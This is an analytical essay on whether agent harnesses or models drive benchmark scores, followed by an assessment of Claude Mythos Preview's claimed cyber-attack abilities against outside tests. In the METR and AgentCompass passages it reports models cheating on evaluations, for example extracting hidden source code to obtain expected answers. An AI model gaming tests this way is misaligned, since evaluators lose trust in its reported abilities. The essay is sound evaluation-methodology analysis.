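Zhang and colleagues make the most careful case for the slogan. They limit it to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and claim that the harness often accounts for at least as much of the variation in scores there as the model does. They say an experiment would refute this if it varied both and found that the model mattered more. *How good is your harness?*, also presented at ICML in 2026, supports them in part. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness raised scores about as much as picking the best model.

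The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores, in percentage points, when only the harness or only the model changes.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Same model, different harnesses | Same harness, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 and five rivals | SWE-bench Pro | 9.5 (Opus 4.5 only) | 4.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues, June version | GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6-flash and others | 350 bug reports | 12.5 and 27.4 | 29.4 |
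| Huang and Sun | GPT-5.5 and others | Agents' Last Exam | 5 to 6 | 18.0 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and three others | Terminal-Bench 4 | 6 to 27 | 43 to 54 |
| Koc and colleagues, top five models | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and three others | ShellBench | 9.9 (median) | 15.2 (median) |
| Koc and colleagues, eleven models | The same five and six weaker ones | ShellBench | 6.2 (median) | 45.7 (median) |

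The slogan is wrong as a general statement. In every study here except the SWE-bench Pro comparison, changing the model moved scores more than changing the harness did. Even among the top five models in ShellBench, the model accounts for 65.6% of the variation and the harness for 16.5%, so the pattern isn't only due to most of the rows including models of very different strength. It also holds for the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam, not just for ShellBench tasks, which take only a few minutes.

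The slogan does hold for models with nearly equal scores. The same calculation on ShellBench's three leaders alone, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attributes about 2% of the variation to the model, 55% to the harness and 43% to particular pairings and chance. The model's small share is partly inevitable, since the three models' averages are only 1.1 points apart. But launch posts often compare models this close. For example, Anthropic's 4.4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierSWE v2 is smaller than the effect of changing the harness for several models in these studies.

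Larger gaps between models are harder to attribute to the harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored at most 49.3% on ShellBench in any of the five harnesses, while Fable 5.2 scored at least 60.0% in all of them. To attribute that difference to the harness, someone would need one that worked much better for Opus 5.5 than any of the five, and would have to show that it didn't also improve Fable 5.2's score.

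## How evaluators separate the model from the harness

An agent's score always depends on both its model and its harness, so no test can measure the model alone. Evaluators can only change one and see how the score changes. They do this in several ways, which can give different answers about the same two models, as this invented example shows.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
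| Model A | 40 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Average | 45 | 53.5 | 49.25 |

Model B leads by 10 points in harness X, and model A leads by 3 in harness Y. B scores 3.5 points higher than A when averaged over both harnesses, and scores are 8.5 points higher in Y than in X when averaged over both models. But moving from X to Y adds 15 points to A's score and only 2 to B's. The 13-point difference between those gains is called the interaction.

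If the models and harnesses did not interact, the gap between A and B would be the same in both harnesses, and it would be reasonable to call it the gap between the models. B's average lead of 3.5 points is an imperfect substitute because it depends on giving X and Y equal weight. If more than 77% of users worked in Y, an average weighted by use would put A ahead. So a model has no single score of its own. A scores 40 in one harness and 55 in the other, and its score in an untested harness is unknown.

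### One harness for every model

The simplest design runs all the models in the same harness, so that nobody mistakes a difference in set-up for a difference between models. Scores from developers' own tests lack this protection. *AgentCompass* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reports tests of seven models under common settings. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on DeepSearchQA, a research benchmark, and GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points above its official result on SWE-bench Pro. GLM-5.2's higher score may not be more accurate than the official one, because the laboratory's software flagged behaviour that looked like cheating in 39% of the model's successful coding runs, though it didn't establish that the behaviour had produced the answers.

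In the invented example, an evaluator who used only harness X would report that B leads by 10 points, which is true in X but not in Y. A single harness is good enough when one model is so much stronger that it would win in any reasonable harness, but the evaluator can't tell whether that is the case without trying others.

A model can also score badly because it can't operate the harness. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore count separately how often a run ends normally and produces output the grader can mark, whether right or wrong. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) tested agents on medical tasks and found that harnesses usually differed more in how often agents answered than in how well they did on the questions answered in every harness.

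### One model in many harnesses

The reverse design keeps the model fixed and varies the harness. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public results for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, ranging from 58.0% in Claude Code to 79.8% in ForgeCode. The harness may not explain the whole range, though. The entries come from nine organizations, which may have used different effort settings, and ForgeCode lost ten points in an audit when clean runs replaced tainted ones.

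Luck could also explain a difference in scores. Liu and Han compared each change of harness with a plain rerun. They calculate that a test of 45 tasks would detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while a test of 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Many published gains from changing the harness are smaller than a dozen points, and some are smaller than 5.

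Two harnesses usually differ in dozens of ways, so evaluators can't tell which one caused even a reliable difference in results. To get around this, Wang and colleagues built a small harness in which they could turn off the summarizing of old history, the written plan or the direct listing of tools while leaving everything else unchanged. They found that hiding the tools behind a search function, which is meant to save tokens, can use more tokens or reduce accuracy.

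This design can't compare models, and its results may not carry over from one model to another. In the invented example, harness Y is worth 15 points with model A but 2 with model B.

### Every model in every harness

A full grid reveals the interaction. Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on disclosing the harness, set the minimum at two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, time limits and grading throughout. The analyst then splits each score into parts:

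score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + luck

If luck is ignored, model A's score of 40 in harness X is the overall average of 49.25, minus 1.75 for the model, 4.25 for the harness and 3.25 for the interaction. Squaring each effect and summing over the four cells attributes 10% of the variation to the model, 57% to the harness and 33% to the interaction. With only one run per cell, an analyst can't tell the interaction from luck, so a good grid includes repeats. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, and attributed about a quarter of the variation to the harness and its interaction with the model.

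In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, scores varied 7.8 times as much between harnesses as between models. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. By the calculation above, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variation and the model for 3%. But they had picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard, and had deliberately built the weakest harness without retries, checks or any way to compress the history. These choices were bound to give a high ratio, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it is universal.

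The same paper reports that the ranking of two models reversed from one harness to another in six of nine comparisons. If the three models had been equally good, luck alone would have produced four or five reversals. Two of the rankings depended on a single run out of 200.

Testing more models in more harnesses can reveal bad pairings that averages hide. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Qwen3.8-27B was the weakest model on average, and the harness Goose was slightly below average. From those averages, we would expect the pair to score about 50, but it scored 25.9. They ran each combination only once, but luck can't explain a 24-point shortfall over so many tasks.

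Grids are expensive to run because every added model has to go through every harness. Yao and colleagues needed 20,454 runs, including those for some extra tasks involving images. The percentages also apply only to the models and harnesses in the grid. Adding one very weak model would make the choice of model look more important, and adding one broken harness would do the same for the choice of harness.

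### An incomplete grid: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Researchers can save money by analysing tests that others have already run. *Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports scores and costs across 18 models and eight benchmarks. The leaderboard usually runs each model in a harness made for the benchmark and in one general-purpose harness.

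They first converted each score p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 94% to 95% counts for nearly five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. They then fitted a regression that predicts the converted score from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained about 52% of the variation (an adjusted R² of 0.519).

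Most of the harnesses were used on only one benchmark, so a regression on all the variables at once might have made a harness look effective only because its benchmark was easy. To avoid this, Gundlach and colleagues kept the benchmark and the cost in the regression and added either the models or the harnesses. Adding the harnesses explained more of the remaining variation than adding the models did.

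Costs differed even more than scores. In the strongest cases, switching from the general-purpose harness to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in AI cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, which would make such a switch equivalent to about two years of progress.

The main weakness is that nearly every comparison uses the same general-purpose harness as its baseline. That harness requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search, and it did very badly on some tasks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 12% in this harness and 46% in a specialised one. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to this baseline, and that a worse one with no tools would have made the other harnesses look extremely good.

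The regression may also understate the importance of the model. Stronger models tend to cost more, so controlling for cost probably removes some of the effect of model quality too. The finding is therefore about what buyers get for their money, and doesn't show that harnesses matter more than models for raw ability.

The data also show that model rankings can change with the harness. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, two models chosen at random had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order when the harness changed, compared with 50% for a coin toss. On SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, the order mostly stayed the same.

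### A deliberately minimal harness

Some evaluators try to measure the model more directly by removing as much of the harness as they can. This works well for some coding tasks, such as those in SWE-bench Verified, where mini-SWE-agent gets scores similar to those of much larger harnesses.

The amount of work a harness does matters more than the length of its code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines ComtradeBench, in which an agent must download trade records from an unreliable mock service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit a clean set. On the published leaderboard, two frontier models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5. A simple script with no AI scored 96.8.

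The harness retried failed downloads, fetched every page, cleaned the records and submitted them, while the model only filled in a few blanks. The paper proposes three levels for how much of this work a harness does, and calls handing decisions back to the model "de-scaffolding".

| Level | What the harness decides | What the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everything that makes the task hard | Which query to run and similar details |
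| L1 | How to fetch the pages and write the final file | Whether to retry or skip after a fault |
| L2 | Nothing important | Everything, including the final list of records |

The middle level was useless on this benchmark. The model never chose to skip in 120 runs, so the test couldn't show whether a model made that decision well.

The grader was faulty too. It checked whether the submission had the right form and matched the agent's own description of it, but never compared the records with the correct ones, so an invented set got the same mark as the true set, 0.987 out of 1. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested the two repairs separately and together on seven models. With the original harness, all seven tied under either grader. With the repaired harness, L2, and the old grader, the models' marks differed but didn't reflect which models had the right records. Only the two repairs together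 gave a meaningful ranking. In the full test of eight models, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.974 and two older open models scored zero.

Their rule for reading a score is that the model must make every decision the benchmark claims to measure. If it doesn't, the evaluator should either hand those decisions back to the model or describe the result as the whole system's. L2 also requires the model to type out all the cleaned records, so a weak model could make good decisions about faults and still score zero because it couldn't reproduce a long list.

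Even a minimal harness favours models that set their own time limits and keep track of their own work over models that rely on the harness for those things. A buyer whose product will provide that help may learn little from a test without it.

### METR's time horizon, and whether Claude Code would lengthen it

METR, whose 50% time horizon is among the most quoted measures of AI progress, mostly uses simple or general-purpose harnesses. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test Claude Code or Codex, which the post credits with much of the improvement that programmers noticed during 2025. If that were right, METR's figures would be too low.

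METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates this figure, the length of task (in human time) at which a model succeeds half the time. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of people's successful times. METR runs an agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

Here t is the time a person needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which the probability of success is one half. If h were 2 hours and b were 1, the model would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

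The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep working. It also doesn't show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times used to measure difficulty come from people new to the project, and its regular staff would be faster.

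In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

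In February 2026 METR tested whether the companies' own harnesses would lengthen the time horizon compared with its two usual harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and more copies rate the proposals, with only the top-rated action going ahead. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in both Triframe and Codex.

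To account for chance, METR used the bootstrap, a method that draws many random samples from the results and repeats the calculation on each. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of them, so Triframe may have an advantage, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

These percentages show how often one harness came out ahead, not by how much, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible. But the result counts against the idea that METR had missed a large improvement. METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and seen no major gains.

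METR checked whether the test might have been unfair to the commercial products. It had limited Opus 4.5 to 8 million tokens, and the score in Claude Code was still rising near that limit. METR reran that test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR also found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored them.

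The test had limitations. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might have done better in that harness, though METR's researcher doubted that it would have doubled the time horizon. METR's adaptations of the two products were still rough. The companies also built both products mainly for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user to respond.

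Later comparisons with newer models, which use benchmark scores instead of time horizons, had similar results. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well in mini-SWE-agent as in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra scored 2 to 5 points lower in Codex than in the best alternative harness on each of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. Neither study suggests that testing these models in a simple harness greatly understates what they can do.

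A bigger problem for the time horizon is that METR's tasks have become too short for the models. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. A METR contributor who replied to the critical post rejected the charge about harnesses but conceded that METR had too few long tasks. In November, METR added much longer ones, Newsroom America reports.

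### The best result over several harnesses

To estimate the most a model can do, an evaluator tries several harnesses, prompts and budgets and keeps the best combination. This is called elicitation, and any ability it fails to bring out is the elicitation gap. The result is a lower bound on what the model can do, because success in one harness shows that the model has the ability, while a model that fails in five might still succeed in a sixth.

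Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses to measure how much the harness affects scores. He had published a prediction that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results showed the opposite. Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst harness, 28 points on the harder questions, when he excluded runs spoiled by a software fault. When he counted those runs as failures, the gap was 14 points. Part of the gap may also come from web tools, because the simplest harness had different ones from the other two.

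Choosing the best of several results also biases the score upward. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, whichever of five harnesses it uses, and an evaluator runs 100 tasks in each harness. The highest of the five scores will average about 56% by luck alone. METR guards against this by choosing and adjusting the harness on a small set of tasks and then measuring the time horizon on a separate, larger set.

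Matching harnesses to models may help only modestly on new tasks. Yao and colleagues chose a harness for each model using one set of tasks, then tested the choice on another. The share of tasks completed in full was 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points higher than with one good harness for everything. Average scores, which include partial credit, hardly changed.

Unequal tuning effort can also make a comparison unfair. For its original paper on time horizons, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the others, according to Starace. That is reasonable when testing whether a particular model might be dangerous, but in a ranking it favours the models that got more tuning.

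An evaluator also has to decide what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. METR believes the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them might alter the result without changing what the model can do.

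### Proposals for disclosure, and the case for testing whole products

Readers can't tell how much of a score is due to the model unless they know which harness produced it. Zhang and colleagues want every agent result to come with a "Harness Card" describing the harness's tools, time limits, handling of history, retries, checks and permissions. Vats and Golev also ask for the number of tokens and the waiting time. Gorinova and colleagues would make leaderboards record the exact versions of the model, harness, test environment and tasks, and require at least one extra run that changes something other than the model.

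The harness version matters because popular harnesses change more than twice a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite. In one case, 35 successive releases nearly doubled token use without significantly improving the score. Liu and Han also recommend reporting a rerun alongside any difference between harnesses.

Even a company that fully describes its harness may have picked the one that makes its model look best. If the harness is closed, as Claude Code is, outsiders also have to trust much of the description.

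Gorinova and colleagues, who work at the software company Tessl and have built a harness, support disclosure but argue that the model is the wrong thing to measure. They say a benchmark should score the whole system, including whether people accept its work, because programmers use a model together with its tools, instructions and tests. Zhang and colleagues agree that a buyer benefits from a better harness and should count it, but reply that a ranking of models still has to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Their reply is right for launch posts, which usually credit the model by name, but a company that advertises the whole product can fairly report the whole product's score.

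The right design therefore depends on the question, as the invented models A and B show.

| Question | Suitable design | Answer for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better? | Both models in every harness that people are likely to use, with repeats | B by 10 points in X, A by 3 points in Y |
| Which product should a team buy? | The actual combinations on the team's own work, with the cost recorded | B if the team has to use X; otherwise A in Y, unless it costs much more |
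| What is the most each model can do? | The best of several well-tuned harnesses, confirmed on fresh tasks | At least 55 for A and 52 for B |

Adding a minimal harness helps answer the first question, because it shows how much a model can do without help. The third question matters most for dangerous abilities, since an attacker can choose whichever harness works best.

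## Claude Mythos Preview: the announcement and the outside tests

Finding a security flaw and exploiting it are different skills. Finding a flaw means noticing that part of a program can go wrong in a way that threatens security. Exploiting it means building something that makes the program go wrong to an attacker's advantage, for instance by giving the attacker control of the machine. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can often repair a flaw that nobody has worked out how to exploit.

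On 7 April 2026 Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in both. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), it wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. In a few weeks Mythos had found thousands that the software's developers didn't know about, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a few in detail and said that the model had found nearly all of those without human steering. It highlighted three, which maintainers had already patched:

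- OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had contained a flaw for 27 years that let an attacker crash any machine running it.
- FFmpeg, a widely used video program, had contained one for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had reached five million times.
- In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

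The OpenBSD and FFmpeg examples are mostly evidence about finding flaws, and the Linux one is mostly evidence about exploiting them.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to eleven partners in Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the current price of Fable 5.2. Anthropic also published cryptographic commitments to the details of many unpatched flaws. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organizations.

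### The critics' objections

Gary Marcus replied a day later with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. One reason was that Anthropic had tested the model with "sandboxing" turned off. A sandbox is a barrier that stops a successful attack on one part of a system from spreading to the rest. Newport relayed a similar complaint from Philo Groves, who noted that Mythos's attack on the Firefox browser required common security features to be off and built on earlier results from Claude Opus. The objection is valid for that test, which didn't show that Mythos could attack an ordinary user's browser. It was also a fair answer to the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman, who had worried about children accidentally blowing up the power grid. But the objection didn't settle whether the model would succeed with the protections on.

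Marcus and Newport also argued that the gain was incremental. Newport pointed out that Mythos scored 83.1% on a well-known security benchmark, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 exploitable flaws. He suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to a few benchmarks.

The CyberGym benchmark can't settle this, because it only tests whether a model can crash a program when given a description of a known flaw. It doesn't test whether the model can find flaws or turn them into serious attacks, and scores were already close to the maximum. The increase from 500 flaws found to thousands is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic may simply have searched longer with Mythos.

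Other critics objected that nobody could check the claims. Schneier (2026), a well-known security expert, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and complained that Anthropic refused to release details and just said "trust us". Outsiders can't verify thousands of flaws without seeing them, though publishing unpatched ones would have helped attackers. Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That claim needed evidence too, and the critics relied heavily on a single experiment.

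### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes how the company gave eight cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, which Mythos had found and exploited by itself. The smallest model used 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one model fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, and another partly did.

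Fort's result spread quickly and began to look like several separate results. Newport cited a report from the head of the AI company Hugging Face, then Fort's experiment, then a statement by Schneier. A reader pointed out that the Hugging Face executive was only quoting Fort's experiment. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, Schneier had also relied mainly on that experiment, and he advises AISLE.

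Fort gave the models in the experiment the isolated function that contained the flaw, explained its role and asked for a security assessment. For the OpenBSD flaw, his question also pointed to the behaviour that caused the problem. Mythos, by contrast, had started with a whole program and a short instruction to find a flaw in it. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own, but argued that a well-designed harness would narrow the search for them.

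Even as a test of recognition, the experiment was incomplete until it included safe code. Fort gave models the FreeBSD function both before and after its repair, as a reader, Chase Brower, had suggested. The six models in his published comparison spotted the flaw in the original every time, but they also reported a flaw in the repaired version in 12 of 18 runs. A report of a flaw was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there (100% against 67%). The smallest model called both versions vulnerable every time, so its success on the original code is no evidence that it could tell flawed code from safe code.

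The repaired version resembles the flawed function more than most code does, so the rate of false alarms across a whole program would probably be lower. But in a program with 10,000 functions, even a 5% rate would produce 500 false alarms. Fort reasonably concluded that the harness has to catch these errors.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to the task Mythos had been given. It put several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in Claude Code and asked them to find flaws in the files that contained the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. According to the essay, none of the models identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. AISLE later built a harness in which cheap models rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw, but it doesn't claim in its write-up that they found the OpenBSD one.

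AISLE's everyday work is better evidence against the idea that Mythos was a leap in finding flaws. From mid-2025, AISLE's system found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, in over 30 projects, including all 12 in one security release of OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet. The company used models from several developers, and Fort says Anthropic's were not consistently the best. So a good harness could find old flaws in heavily tested software before Mythos existed. Fort conceded more on exploitation, writing that the creative engineering in Anthropic's examples was where a model like Mythos "genuinely separates" from the cheap ones.

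### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, tested Mythos in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag, in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

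Each of those tasks tests a skill in isolation. To test a long attack, AISI had built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of a human expert's time. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still making progress at that limit, so AISI expected it to score higher with more tokens.

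The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems along the way.

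AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it about as capable as Mythos, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This looked bad for Anthropic because OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5 to the public, but AISI had used an early version of Mythos for the comparison. The Glasswing partners had received a stronger version on 7 April. In AISI's tests, that version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

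Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement on "The Last Ones". If the two versions were equally good, a gap as large as 6 successes against 3 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Completing "Cooling Tower" at all is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had done it before.

AISI's tests also suggest that Mythos was a bigger advance than the existing trend predicted. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that AI's abilities in cybersecurity were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a one-time jump.

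### Exploitation: about seven months ahead of the trend

In May, two new benchmarks made it possible to measure exploitation properly. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives the flawed code and the official fix, and must build a working exploit with the engine's sandbox switched on. Mythos gained full control of the engine with 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the same harness, and GPT-5.5 did so at most twice in a proprietary harness. Control of the engine is roughly control of one browser tab, not the whole computer. Still, the result largely answers Marcus's complaint about sandboxing, and the gap within the shared harness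 came from the model.

ExploitGym, a benchmark from several universities, is broader, with 898 known flaws, but it normally runs with the protections off. With a limit of two hours per task, Mythos exploited 157 of the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws can be exploited this way, so Mythos succeeded on about 27% of the exploitable ones and Opus 4.6 on under 3%. The same two models had looked fairly close on CyberGym.

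Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks. ExploitBench is scored automatically, and its developers verified the results using the full transcripts, which Anthropic gave them. That makes a large error unlikely, though neither benchmark's result is fully independent.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into a single index. It then fitted a straight line to the scores of models released since early 2025. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of that trend, which would have reached the same score around November 2026. The 90% interval was 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

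Four benchmarks account for much of the jump: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped to develop. SCONE-bench tests whether models can steal simulated money from smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency. Mythos gets 100% on it in the index because Anthropic said the model had exploited every contract it tried. That test had only 12 contracts, with eight attempts at each, so the score is weak evidence. The AISI and ExploitBench results are much stronger evidence, and they also show a jump.

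Epoch AI also explained why so many people saw no difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Some were citing tests of the early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others were using nearly saturated benchmarks. The security company XBOW tested Mythos and called it a major advance, but thought GPT-5.5 was probably the better choice for most uses because it cost much less.

### Finding flaws: better models or more money?

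Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was a big advance in finding flaws, because no public benchmark could separate the best models on that skill. Instead, it counted the serious flaws added to the public CVE register for software from 21 notable organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The timing fits both the release of Mythos and a surge in spending. At Anthropic's prices, $100 million would pay for Mythos to read 4 trillion tokens. OpenAI was funding a similar programme, Daybreak. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. The security researcher LiveOverflow found that small models could match large ones if he ran them several times, though he didn't measure how many false alarms they raised.

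Partners' reports are mixed on this point. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April and credited 271 of them to Mythos, more than it had fixed in the previous 15 months. It rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers, but said the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said AI had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but it was describing the best models in general, including OpenAI's. The clearest outside evidence for an advance comes from XBOW, which found Mythos substantially better than GPT-5.5 at identifying flaws in websites from source code alone.

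Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos mainly raised fewer false alarms and ranked its findings better. Reducing false alarms can matter as much as finding more flaws. Suppose two tools each find 100 real flaws, but 90% of the first tool's reports are correct and only 20% of the second's are. Maintainers would have to check 111 reports from the first tool and 500 from the second. If each report took two hours to check, the more accurate tool would save almost 800 hours.

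### Many findings, few fixes

Glasswing's published results suggest that the model often overrates the severity of the flaws it finds. By 22 May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, deserved the high or critical rating. A later analysis found a similar gap. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws in that analysis high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

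VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, has followed the project since April to see whether the claims were hype. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyses the figures Anthropic published on 2 November for open-source software.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws reported by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
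| Judged valid in that check | 6,009 |
| Listed in Anthropic's public ledger | 7,349 |
| Marked in the ledger as duplicates or withdrawn | 2,073 |
| Reported to maintainers and not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |

Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, called this "a staggering failure". Figures in Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, show that of the 5,276 findings left after duplicates and withdrawals, 92% were with maintainers and 4% were marked fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings in total but only 15 fixes.

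The figure of 217 undercounts repairs. Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, which also suggests the ledger lags. KIberblick adds that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Anthropic says its first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but outsiders can't check that number.

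Even 629 is small compared with 37,966. Anthropic blames the gap on a shortage of people to check and fix the flaws. In October it admitted in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It then began offering maintainers free scans, and sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked for them. This moved much of the work from Anthropic to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. KIberblick runs a much smaller AI search, checks every finding before reporting it, and says that maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports.

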